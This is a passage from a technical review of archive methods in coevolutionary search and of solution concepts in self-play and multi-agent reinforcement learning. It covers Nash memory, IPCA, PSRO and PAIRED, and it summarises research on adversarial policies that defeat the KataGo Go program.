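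The programmer can also separate the archive from the final choice. Popovici divides an algorithm into an exploration mechanism, which chooses the next encounter, and an output mechanism, which chooses the answer from the results so far. A programmer could therefore use a monotonic archive to preserve useful learners and tests, but output the learner with the highest expected quality. In the example above, the programmer would report A and accept a 6% chance that the answer had got worse.

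## Archives that guarantee monotonic progress

A coevolutionary search has to try many new candidates, most of them worse than their parents, without losing the good ones it has already found. *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (De Jong, 2004) assigns these two jobs to separate parts of the program. The generator proposes new learners and tests. The archive stores some of them and discards the rest, and the program takes its answer from the archive.

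The generator can be an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm. It normally plays its candidates against archive members and may also breed from those members. Since new candidates come only from the generator, an archive can guarantee only that its answer doesn't get worse and that any change improves it in some respect.

De Jong also wants an archive to cover many kinds of problems, to accept small improvements, and to use little computation and storage. None of the archives below does all of this.

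### Keeping past champions

According to de Jong, most archives in the coevolution literature keep the fittest individuals of the last m generations and test current learners against a sample of them. The hall of fame, which Jaśkowski and Krawiec call one of the oldest and simplest archives, keeps the champion of every generation.

These archives select tests for difficulty rather than for how well they distinguish learners. If the program scores tests by how badly learners do on them, the archive can fill up with copies of t0, on which every learner scores 0, and then it can't distinguish A from D.

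A limit on m brings back forgetting. If a population plays rock for 30 generations and the store holds the last 20 champions, the store contains only rock, and the usual cycle can continue.

### Beating everything found so far

Christopher Rosin's covering competitive algorithm guarantees monotonic progress if its archive never discards anything. It alternates between searching for a learner that beats every test in the archive and searching for a test that beats every learner in the archive. Each new learner beats all the tests found so far, so the list of tests that the latest learner beats can only grow.

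Suppose a learner in the four-learner matrix beats a test if it scores at least 4 on it. The search starts with t1 and finds A, which beats it. It then finds t3, which beats A, and next finds B, which beats both t1 and t3. No test beats B, so the search ends.

If a learner instead needs at least 5 to win, the search again finds A and then t3, but now no learner beats both t1 and t3, so the method stalls with A as its latest answer. De Jong points out that when tests conflict, the search gets stuck at any learner it reaches on the Pareto front. The dominance tournament has the same problem when used as an archive, because it also requires a newcomer to beat everything on its list.

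This kind of search can be fast when an unbeatable learner exists. *A Competitive Approach to Game Learning* (Rosin and Belew, 1996) gives a competitive algorithm that solves a game after a number of strategies polynomial in lg|H|, lg|X| and k. H and X are the two players' strategy sets, and k is roughly the smallest number of opponents needed to expose every imperfect strategy. Because lg is the base-2 logarithm, lg|H| is only 100 for strategies of 100 bits. The result is less useful if k is very large.

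### Nash memory

Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, designed an archive that doesn't need an unbeatable strategy, because its answer is a mixed strategy. The original version of this Nash memory applies to symmetric zero-sum games. It has two parts: N holds the strategies in the current mixture, and M holds other strategies that may be useful later. In outline, an update works like this:

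1. The search proposes new strategies.
2. The program works out the payoffs between the new strategies and those in N and M.
3. It finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these strategies.
4. Strategies with a positive probability in the equilibrium go into N, and the rest go into M.

Step 3 is a linear programming problem, which Wang (2017), in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory*, sets out. If p_i is the probability of strategy i, the program maximises v subject to

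v ≤ Σ_i p_i G(i,j) for every stored opponent j,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The largest possible v is the best payoff that a mixture can guarantee against the stored opponents.

In a symmetric zero-sum game this value is 0, so the mixture at least breaks even against every strategy in the memory. If the memory never discards a strategy, the set of strategies against which the mixture breaks even can only grow. Ficici and Pollack compare this to a ratchet. The mixture may still lose to a strategy that the search hasn't found.

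Ficici and Pollack demonstrated Nash memory on Watson and Pollack's intransitive numbers game and compared it with the hall of fame and the dominance tournament. The strategies (5, 5), (6, 3) and (4, 4) from the earlier example show how the three methods differ. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each generation's champion is one of these three, after 300 generations the hall of fame contains 300 champions but only three distinct strategies. The dominance tournament stops after listing two of the three. Nash memory keeps all three and plays each with probability 1/3.

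Suppose the search then finds (6, 6). It beats (5, 5) and (4, 4), and draws with (6, 3) because both have a 6 in the first dimension, which decides that contest. Counting a win as 1, it averages 2/3 against the mixture, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium. Playing (6, 6) every time is an equilibrium, and Nash memory can switch to it. A dominance tournament that had listed (5, 5) and (6, 3) would reject (6, 6) because it only draws with (6, 3).

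### Why the unused strategies matter

The same calculation on the four-learner matrix shows what M is for. Suppose the program already has t1, t2 and t3 and finds the learners in the order B, A, C.

| Learner found | Best mixture | Guaranteed payoff | Learners in N | Learners in M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | B alone | 4 | B | none |
| A | B alone | 4 | B | A |
| C | half A, half C | 4.5 | A, C | B |

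When only A and B are available, playing A with probability a gives an expected payoff of 4 − 4a on t3. Any use of A lowers the guarantee, so A gets probability zero and goes into M.

When C arrives, the best mixture is the equilibrium worked out earlier, half A and half C, which guarantees 4.5.

If the program had discarded A because it wasn't in the mixture, adding C would not have helped. Playing C with probability c alongside B gives 4 − 4c on t1, so C would also have had a probability of zero. Neither A nor C improves on B's guarantee without the other, so an archive that discards every newcomer it can't use immediately might never find the better mixture.

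B also remains useful after it moves to M. Suppose the search finds another test, on which A and C both score 0 and B scores 4. The mixture of A and C now guarantees 0, and the best choice the stored learners allow is again to play B. The guaranteed payoff over known tests falls from 4.5 to 4 because the new test exposes a weakness in the earlier mixture, not because the archive has failed.

De Jong notes that the guarantee holds only if M can grow without limit. If M has a fixed size, the program may have to delete strategies arbitrarily, and nothing identifies A as the one to keep before C arrives. A large M may work well in practice, since the chance of deleting the wrong strategy may be small, but the proof no longer applies.

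De Jong also compares the mixture with the Pareto front. An equilibrium may need far fewer learners than the front contains, which makes it more efficient to use. But there may be several equilibria, and some may include dominated learners.

### Games with two different sides

Many problems aren't symmetric because learners and tests are often different kinds of thing, such as valve placements and damage scenarios. Wang describes a way to make some of these problems symmetric by joining each learner to a test to form a single player. When two players meet, each player's learner faces the other's test, and each player's payoff is its total over both encounters.

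This restricts the mixtures the memory can represent. A pair's probability applies to both its learner and its test, so the program can't adjust the two separately. Suppose A's payoffs on t1 and t2 are 18 instead of 9. The equilibrium then plays A with probability ⅓ and t3 with probability ⅔. A memory containing only the pairs (A, t3) and (C, t1) can't represent this equilibrium, because A and t3 would have the same probability.

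*The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the monotonic guarantee to games whose sides differ. Parallel Nash Memory keeps a separate memory for each side, so the probabilities assigned to learners don't constrain those assigned to tests.

Oliehoek, Savani and Gallego later applied the method to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. Ordinary training can stop at a local equilibrium that is far from a Nash equilibrium. They instead treat training as a finite game in mixed strategies, and report solutions that were less exploitable than those from two standard approaches. The method is guaranteed to end at a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, roughly one that neither side can improve on with the search effort available to it, so the guarantee still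 depends on the search that generates new candidates.

Wang used an extended version of Nash memory to infer how robots behave. Models of a robot's behaviour evolved to pass as the real robot, while classifiers evolved to distinguish the models from the robot. Wang reports faster convergence on a task in which robots gather, but the thesis gives incompatible figures for the reduction in computation time. The abstract says Nash memory reduced it by 35.4%, while the introduction says to 35%, which would be a 65% reduction.

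### A monotonic archive for the Pareto front

The Pareto front isn't a monotonic solution concept by Ficici's standard. De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) guarantees progress towards the front by a different standard, which applies to tests that a learner either passes or fails. A learner solves a set of tests if it passes every test in the set.

Let Lₜ and Tₜ be the archived learners and tests at time t. Progress is monotonic if two conditions hold for every later time t′:

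1. If one learner in Lₜ solves some set of tests from Tₜ, then one learner in Lₜ′ solves that set too.
2. One learner in Lₜ′ solves some set of tests from Tₜ′ that no learner in Lₜ solves.

The first condition rules out losses, and the second requires a gain. In the six-test table near the start, L1 passes T1 to T4, and L2 passes T3, T5 and T6. An archive holding both learners solves every subset of {T1, T2, T3, T4} and every subset of {T3, T5, T6}. It doesn't solve {T1, T5}, because neither learner passes both tests. Adding a learner that passed only T1 and T5 would therefore count as progress, even though L1 already passes T1 and L2 already passes T5.

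Storing every learner and test would satisfy the first condition but take too much space. IPCA discards some learners by repeating these steps:

1. Remove any archived learner that another archived learner dominates on the archived tests.
2. Ask the generator for new learners and tests.
3. Provisionally add the new tests that help to show that a new learner is useful.
4. Add each new learner that is useful on the enlarged set of tests. A learner is useful if no archived learner dominates it or has exactly the same results.
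5. If any learner has entered, make the additions permanent. Otherwise, go back to the previous archive.

Step 3 also adds a new test if it defeats a new learner that no archived test defeats. The archive never removes a test that has entered permanently.

### The proof and its limits

For the first condition, suppose that learner L solves a set of archived tests. If L stays, the archive still solves the set. L can leave only if another learner dominates it on all the archived tests, which always include the set because the archive never removes tests. The dominating learner passes every archived test that L passes, so it also solves the set. The same argument applies if that learner is later replaced.

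For the second condition, suppose a new learner L′ enters, and consider the set of all archived tests it passes. If an earlier learner L had solved that set, L would pass every test that L′ passes. L can't have the same results as L′, so it would also pass a test that L′ fails. L would then dominate L′, and IPCA would have rejected L′. Therefore, no earlier learner can have solved the set.

De Jong's published proof cites only the rule against identical results at this step. That rule alone isn't enough, because L could differ from L′ by passing an extra test. The rule against dominated newcomers covers this case, so the theorem holds.

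The first condition protects abilities only on tests that the archive contains. Suppose again that a learner passes a test by scoring at least 4, so A passes t1 and t2, and B passes all three tests. If the archive contains A and t1, and the generator proposes B without t3, IPCA rejects B because its result is the same as A's. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the archive doesn't contain t3, but B is better than the learner the archive keeps. B can enter later if the generator proposes it again, either together with t3 or after t3 has entered.

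If there are finitely many learners and tests, and the generator can always produce any of them, the archive eventually reaches the true front, though the argument gives no limit on how long this takes.

The proof also assumes that a learner always gets the same result on a given test, which isn't true of poker. If a weak learner passes each of ten tests half the time, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, so a long search will produce several weak learners that do. The record of such a learner dominates that of any learner that failed one of the ten tests. An archive that never repeats encounters would then replace good learners with the weak one, and the proof would no longer show that the good learners' abilities survive. Repeating encounters reduces this danger but takes more computation.

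### Why the archive can't drop old tests

De Jong shows that an archive can lose abilities if it saves space by keeping only non-dominated learners and non-dominated tests. Suppose learner X passes test T1 and fails test T2. A test succeeds by defeating a learner, so T2 dominates T1, and the archive drops T1. Then learner Y arrives, which passes T2 and fails T1. On the only remaining test, Y dominates X and replaces it, and the archive no longer has a learner that passes T1. If the archive had kept both tests, it would also have kept both learners.

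An archive can also keep several layers of learners. The first layer is the front, the second is what the front would be if the first layer were removed, and so on. The archive also keeps tests that separate learners in neighbouring layers and tests that show differences within a layer.

Suppose the archive has two layers. Learner L1 passes test T1, L2 passes T1 and T2, and L3 passes T1, T2 and T3. Only L2 and L3 fit into the two layers. Both pass T1 and T2, so the archive drops these tests because they no longer separate the stored learners. A new learner, L4, then passes T3 and a new test, T4, but fails T1. It dominates L3 on the remaining tests, so the layers now contain L4 and L3, and only T4 separates them. If L5 passes T4 and another new test, T5, but fails T1, the layers become L5 and L4, neither of which passes T1.

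Adding layers only delays the loss. De Jong shows how to build a similar sequence for any fixed number of layers, so no fixed number guarantees monotonic progress.

### Testing the Pareto archive

De Jong tested IPCA on compare-on-one, using strategies made of three numbers. In this problem, a test is compared with a learner only at the position of the test's largest number. In a harder version, the program rounded each number down to a multiple of 0.25 for comparisons, but offspring inherited the unrounded number. Each mutation added a random amount between −0.15 and +0.1, so about 60% of mutations lowered a number.

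Rounding hides small improvements. A number has to rise by 0.25 to get from the bottom of one step to the next, which takes at least three mutations, and the first two don't affect any result. DELPHI accepts a new learner only if it dominates an existing one, so it rejects the mutations that lead up to a visible improvement.

The generator for IPCA kept populations of 10 learners and 10 tests. Half the offspring came from crossover and half from mutation, and in 10% of cases the generator took a parent from the archive. It gave more credit for results that few other individuals achieved. It also replaced members with newcomers even when their overall scores were only equal, which let numbers drift upwards within a step.

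De Jong measured each learner by its lowest number and averaged the results over 50 runs of 10,000 generations each. IPCA made steady progress on both versions of the problem. DELPHI made steady progress on the version without rounding, and did so faster than IPCA, but it failed on the rounded version, even with crossover.

He also ran two controls on the rounded version. The first used IPCA's generator without the archive. The second rewarded tests for defeating learners and learners for passing tests, but did not reward distinctions. Performance quickly declined in both because harmful mutations built up faster than selection removed them.

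The first control shows that the archive was necessary for this generator to succeed. The comparison with DELPHI is harder to interpret because IPCA also had a more exploratory generator. An archive alone couldn't have made the small hidden improvements, since IPCA rejects a newcomer whose visible results match those of a stored learner. IPCA seems to have succeeded because it combined a generator that could drift with an archive that kept the occasional improvement.

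IPCA's learner archive stayed small, but its test archive grew throughout the run. IPCA evaluates every new learner against the stored tests, so each generation takes more encounters than the last. De Jong identifies this growth as the method's main limitation.

### Saving space with layers

De Jong's layered variant, LAPCA, gives up the guarantee to keep its archives smaller. He reports that it sustained progress on the rounded problem with small, stable archives of both learners and tests.

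Jaśkowski and Krawiec got less favourable results when they compared both archives with their own method, COSA, on compare-on-one without rounding. They ran each method ten times, with a million encounters per run. A larger archive uses more encounters per generation, so the search completes fewer generations. The table gives the average number of generations each method completed.

| Numbers per strategy | COSA | IPCA | LAPCA, 3 layers | LAPCA, 5 layers | LAPCA, 10 layers |
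| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 981 | 408 | 915 | 763 | 488 |
| 3 | 928 | 344 | 381 | 133 | 51 |
| 5 | 706 | 345 | 105 | 59 | 41 |

When each strategy consisted of two numbers, LAPCA reduced the number of encounters as intended and made more progress than IPCA. With three numbers, IPCA overtook all the layered versions. With five, neither method made much progress on a strategy's lowest number, and LAPCA with ten layers completed only 41 generations.

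Jaśkowski and Krawiec suggest that LAPCA's layers filled up with learners that didn't dominate one another, which can happen because LAPCA limits the number of layers but not the number of learners in each. They were surprised, because de Jong had found LAPCA better than IPCA on a similar problem. They suspect the results differed because de Jong's generator used crossover and theirs didn't, but they didn't test this.

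These results weaken the case for giving up the guarantee to save space. On the problems with three and five numbers, the archive with the guarantee usually left more computation for the search than the layered versions did. COSA did even better, though on a problem that suits it, and Jaśkowski and Krawiec do not prove that it makes monotonic progress.

### MaxSolve

De Jong designed MaxSolve (2005) for someone who wants a single learner with the highest expected utility. If the tests are pass-or-fail and equally likely, this is the learner that passes the most. He reports that MaxSolve was more efficient than IPCA on a test problem for a range of parameter values. This is plausible because a user with this goal doesn't need every learner on the front.

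For the six-test table, an archive could keep only L1 and the four tests it passes, and accept a newcomer only if it passed more of those tests than L1. The number of stored tests that the archive's best learner passed could then never fall.

But this archive would be so small that it could reject a better learner. A newcomer that passed T1, T2, T3, T5 and T6 would have a higher average than L1 over all six tests. It would pass only three of the four stored tests, so the archive would reject it. Keeping L2 and the tests it passes would prevent this. As with Nash memory, information that doesn't affect the current answer may be needed to recognise a better one.

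Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, point out that de Jong uses the name MaxSolve for two algorithms, one that guarantees monotonic progress and another that limits archive size and has no such guarantee. They say that these guarantees usually need an unbounded archive, so practical algorithms tend to aim at a solution concept without formally implementing it.

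Their own experiment suggests that an archive isn't always needed for expected utility. They evolved players for the board game Othello, each defined by 64 numbers that gave the value of a piece on each square. The goal was a high average score against random players of the same kind. Every method used a million games, and they ran each method 120 times. They then tested the final players in 50,000 games each.

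| Opponents during evolution | Average score against random players |
| --- | --- |
| Random players, drawn afresh each generation | 86.5% |
| Evolving tests and random players | 86.4% |
| Members of the same population and random players | 83.6% |
| Members of the same population | 80.3% |
| Evolving tests | 80.0% |

None of these methods used an archive. Direct sampling did as well as the best coevolutionary method, which is unsurprising when the training and test opponents come from the same distribution. However, the players trained only on random opponents did relatively poorly against strong ones and were among the worst in a tournament between the methods.

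The experiment therefore supports random sampling when the programmer knows the distribution and can draw from it with little computation. It doesn't show that MaxSolve is unnecessary, since the Othello results of Samothrakis, Lucas and Runarsson suggested the opposite. MaxSolve is more useful when good tests are so rare that random sampling seldom finds them.

### Recent methods with weaker guarantees

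*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) uses a small set of past reference players, which it calls markers. It scores a candidate on both its result against the current marker and its average result against current opponents. The program replaces the current marker only when a candidate meets a threshold for both. The version in the experiments keeps a limited number of old markers and deletes the oldest first.

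The paper's theory covers symmetric, strictly competitive games, in which the players' preferences are exactly opposed. Under further assumptions about noise and sampling, it argues that the search takes much less time to get close to a Nash equilibrium than to leave it again. The expected time before it leaves grows exponentially as random disturbances get smaller. The paper doesn't claim monotonic progress. Its result resembles Benford and Lehre's stability results more than de Jong's guarantee, because the search may move away from the equilibrium but should rarely do so.

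The paper's experimental claims are stronger than its evidence. It calls its marker method the only one with superior final precision and strong convergence in all the games tested. The experiments measured how far each method ended from equilibrium in versions of rock-paper-scissors with 3, 100 and 1,000 strategies. The marker method was closest with 100 strategies, but two other methods were much closer with 3, and another was about ten times closer with 1,000.

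Benford and Lehre offer a guarantee that needs no archive. They study games like Nim and an algorithm that stores a probability for each part of a strategy, samples new strategies, and adjusts the probabilities towards the better samples. They prove that, with high probability, it finds an optimal strategy for a game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes. Unlike IPCA's proof, a proof of this kind shows how long a search is likely to take, but it applies to a particular game, while IPCA's guarantee covers any problem with fixed pass-or-fail results.

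### The archives compared

All the guarantees in the table assume that the program can measure payoffs reliably. The entry for MaxSolve's standard of progress uses the interpretation suggested earlier for pass-or-fail tests.

| Archive | Solution concept | What the archive guarantees | Main assumptions | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall of fame | None specified | Nothing | None | One champion per generation |
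| Covering method | A learner that beats every test | The latest learner beats every test found so far | Such a learner exists | Unbounded |
| Nash memory | Nash equilibrium | The mixture at least breaks even against every stored strategy | Symmetric zero-sum game | Unbounded M |
| Parallel Nash Memory | Nash equilibrium | Monotonic progress for games with different sides | The search can find improving replies for both sides | A memory for each side, unbounded for the full guarantee |
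| IPCA | Pareto front | No loss of a set of archived tests that one learner solves | Fixed pass-or-fail results | Learners can leave, but tests accumulate |
| LAPCA | Pareto front | Nothing | The programmer chooses enough layers | Limited number of layers, but no limit on learners per layer |
| MaxSolve | Maximum expected utility | The highest number of known tests passed doesn't fall | Equally weighted tests | Unbounded for the guarantee; the bounded version has none |

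## Solution concepts in self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning

Many agents that now train against changing opponents are neural networks, which reinforcement learning adjusts by trial and error to raise the reward they collect. The resulting rule for choosing actions, called a policy, corresponds to a strategy in game theory. In self-play, a network's opponent is a copy of itself, so the reward, like subjective fitness in coevolution, measures results only against the current opponent.

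### A loop with a replaceable part

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which work as follows:

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and record their average payoffs in a table.
3. From the table, compute a mixture over each player's stored policies.
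4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
5. Store the new policies and go back to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so training is a single-agent problem of maximising the average payoff against a known distribution. The solution concept in each round is therefore maximum expected utility, with the distribution set by the rule in step 3. PSRO allows any rule there, and several older methods are the same loop with different rules. The table shows what three of them do on the four-learner matrix when A scores 18 instead of 9 on t1 and t2. Each run starts from A and t1 and uses exact best replies.

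| Rule for the mixture | Usual name | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weight on the latest policy | Iterated best response | Alternates between A and C forever, half the time each |
| Equal weight on every policy added so far, counting repeats | Fictitious play | The average of all additions approaches one-third A, two-thirds C |
| Equilibrium of the stored policies | Double oracle | Adds t3, then C, and stops at one-third A, two-thirds C |

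If the programmer instead fixed equal weights on t1, t2 and t3, training would produce A, the solution under maximum expected utility. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current policy, which is still learning, gives ordinary self-play.

The programmer therefore chooses the solution concept by choosing the rule in step 3, although different rules can lead to the same concept. Fictitious play and double oracle both lead to the Nash equilibrium here, but with fictitious play the programmer has to output the average policy, because the latest policy is still A or C.

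PSRO with the equilibrium rule closely resembles Nash memory, the archive that plays an equilibrium mixture of its stored strategies. Both can keep strategies that currently have zero probability in the mixture. But Nash memory takes whatever strategies its search proposes, while PSRO trains each new strategy to beat the current mixture. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best replies, PSRO can stop only at an equilibrium, because step 4 would find a strategy that beats the mixture if one existed. Neural training finds only approximate best replies, so an undiscovered policy may still beat the final mixture. Researchers have noticed the connection between the two methods. For example, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) cites Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory paper.

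Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored policy a minimum probability, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations that those opponents avoid. In the altered matrix, for example, the tests' equilibrium never includes t2. The minimum moves the goal some way towards an average over all stored opponents. With ten policies and their setting of 0.4, each policy gets at least 4%.

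They tried this on Leduc poker, which is played with a six-card deck. Their agents won more from fixed opponents than agents trained by a neural version of fictitious play did, but the fictitious-play agents were less exploitable. An agent's exploitability is how much a best reply could gain against it compared with equilibrium play. A programmer's choice between these agents could reasonably depend on whether they expect weak or expert opponents.

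They also measured how closely agents adapt to the partners they train with. In a laser-tag game, two agents that learned together scored 20.2 points between them on one map. Agents trained the same way but in separate runs scored 5.7 when paired, a loss of 72%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced the loss to 15%. In an apple-gathering game that needed little coordination, agents from separate runs did almost as well together as agents from the same run.

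### Two faster versions that fail

PSRO is slow because it trains one policy at a time, often relearning basic skills from scratch. Deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH) is the parallel version used in laser tag. It trains a fixed number of levels at once, each against a mixture of the levels below. Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against stored policies that it beats or ties.

In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) found that neither variant reliably converged to an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in random zero-sum games with 60 strategies where the program could compute exact best replies. Neither reached low exploitability in Leduc poker.

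Their counterexample to Rectified PSRO adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that earns 2/5 against each of the other three. The equilibrium of the full game is to always play the fourth strategy. Starting from rock, Rectified PSRO adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium of these three gives each a probability of 1/3. It then trains rock against an even mixture of rock and scissors, the two strategies rock doesn't lose to. The best response to that mixture is rock itself, which earns 1/2 compared with the fourth strategy's 2/5, so Rectified PSRO adds nothing. The same happens for paper and scissors, and the search ends. Ordinary PSRO would find the fourth strategy because it would train against an equal mixture of all three, against which the fourth strategy earns 2/5 and the others earn 0.

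If someone added the fourth strategy by hand, the equilibrium rule would give it all the probability. Rectified PSRO therefore identifies an equilibrium correctly but chooses training opponents poorly. The two rules are separate, like Popovici's exploration and output mechanisms, so a programmer can choose the right solution concept for one and undermine it with the other.

DCH instead fails because small random errors in computing the mixture can change the best replies at a lower level, and every level above then has to adjust. McAleer and colleagues found that DCH converged, though sometimes slowly, when they gradually reduced its learning rate.

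Their own method, Pipeline PSRO, also trains several policies in parallel, but it arranges them in levels and permanently stores only the lowest-level policy, once that policy stops improving. The lowest-level policy trains against a fixed mixture of policies, as in ordinary PSRO, while those above it start training early against a mixture that is still changing. If best replies are exact, the method keeps double oracle's convergence guarantee. It converged in all the random games and beat the existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, in 71% of games on average.

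PSRO remains in use. Newer variants include *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to generate policies.

### Training against a designer of mazes

The "opponent" in training can also be the environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, considered a programmer who specifies what an environment can contain, such as walls and a goal, but leaves the layout open. They matched three ways of choosing layouts to rules from decision theory:

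| How the program chooses layouts | Rule | Likely result in a maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | Highest average, with all layouts equally likely | Scattered walls, seldom a real maze |
| An adversary earns the negative of the agent's reward | Best worst case | Goals that nobody can reach |
| An adversary earns the agent's regret | Minimax regret | Hard mazes that someone can solve |

Their method, PAIRED, uses the third rule. Regret is the gap between the best achievable payoff and the agent's own. PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. All three networks learn together. The adversary builds a maze, the antagonist and the agent in training (the protagonist) both try it, and the reward to the adversary and the antagonist is

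antagonist's payoff − protagonist's payoff.

The protagonist gets the negative of this amount. An impossible maze gives both agents 0, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If the antagonist is removed and the adversary gets the negative of the protagonist's payoff, its best choice is to build impossible mazes.

This reward also encourages the adversary to begin with easy mazes. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 minus 0.01 per step, and the protagonist fails both a 20-step maze and a 60-step one. If the antagonist solves both by the shortest route, the adversary receives 0.8 for the short maze and only 0.4 for the long one. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

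Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy if the three networks are in Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player, which makes training a two-player zero-sum game with regret as the payoff.

Without the condition of a joint best reply, the adversary, protagonist and antagonist can be in equilibrium even though the protagonist can't solve a simple maze. Suppose both agents can only walk straight ahead, and the adversary builds a sealed room. The adversary can't gain by changing only the room, because the two agents would still score the same as each other in any other room. Neither agent can gain by learning to turn, because the goal would still be out of reach. The adversary and antagonist could gain only by changing together, as wing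 1 and engine 1 in the aircraft game are useful only together. For equilibria that don't meet the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every layout.

They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at mazes it had never seen. On the harder ones, PAIRED did best:

| Test maze | Random layouts | Worst-case adversary | PAIRED |
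| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

These results support training on difficult but solvable mazes. They don't show that PAIRED reached minimax regret, because testing an agent on a few handmade mazes can't establish its largest regret over all layouts.

Even a perfect minimax-regret agent can have avoidable weaknesses. Suppose one layout hides the goal behind one of two identical doors, and the agent gets 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the layout can only guess, so its expected regret is at least 0.5. Suppose it also scores 0.6 in another maze where 1 is possible. Its regret there is only 0.4, so the adversary keeps building the two doors, and the agent gets no practice in the other maze. Improving there would help the agent but leave its largest regret at 0.5. A programmer who cares about the other maze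 therefore needs another rule for choosing between agents whose largest regrets are equal.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go seems well suited to self-play. It is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so players can reach an equilibrium without randomizing their moves, and an equilibrium strategy also has the best worst case. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search examines possible continuations. The network learns to imitate the moves chosen by the search and to predict who will win.

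*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained adversaries to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing and ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but lost all 1,000 games after they gave KataGo a simple rule against such passes. They then trained another adversary against the protected version, and this one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the ring. The table gives its win rates at different amounts of search, measured in positions examined per move.

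| KataGo's search per move | Protected by the passing rule? | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot without computer help.

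Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended system. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added positions from the attack to its self-play training. For the second, Tseng's team ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer.

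| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
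| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. When it searched at least 16 positions per move, the defender in the nine-round experiment usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new version of the attack could still defeat it. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, the defender made historical progress without reaching global strength.

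These experiments are strong evidence that KataGo's self-play did not produce an equilibrium player. If each player takes each colour half the time and draws are impossible, an equilibrium player wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, it won fewer than 3% of its games against the ring attack.

They also show that strong play against typical opponents can hide a serious weakness. If neither side builds such rings during self-play, a network that misjudges them scores as well as one that doesn't.

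The experiments provide less evidence about which solution concept self-play implemented. Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, so KataGo's training might have had the right goal but explored too little. Neural networks might also have trouble recognising these rings however they are trained. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because a similar weakness appeared with a different network design, but they did not test an agent trained by another method. They suggest trying PSRO, which would train against a mixture of past opponents and help show whether the choice of opponents caused the weakness.

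### Language models as their own opponents

By 2024, researchers were applying self-play to language models, for example with a word game called Adversarial Taboo. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. The model is trained to maximize its expected result against its current self, not to find an equilibrium. In PSRO's terms, this puts all the weight on the policy that is still learning.

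Training has no fixed quantity to maximise under this objective, because the two sides' rewards always add up to zero. Each update improves each side's moves as if the other side's behaviour were fixed, although both sides use the same network and will change together.

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning rather than play, so they judged success with separate reasoning tests. One 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after self-play, compared with 39.7% after imitating 25,000 expert games. These tests are an external standard that the games' payoffs do not determine.

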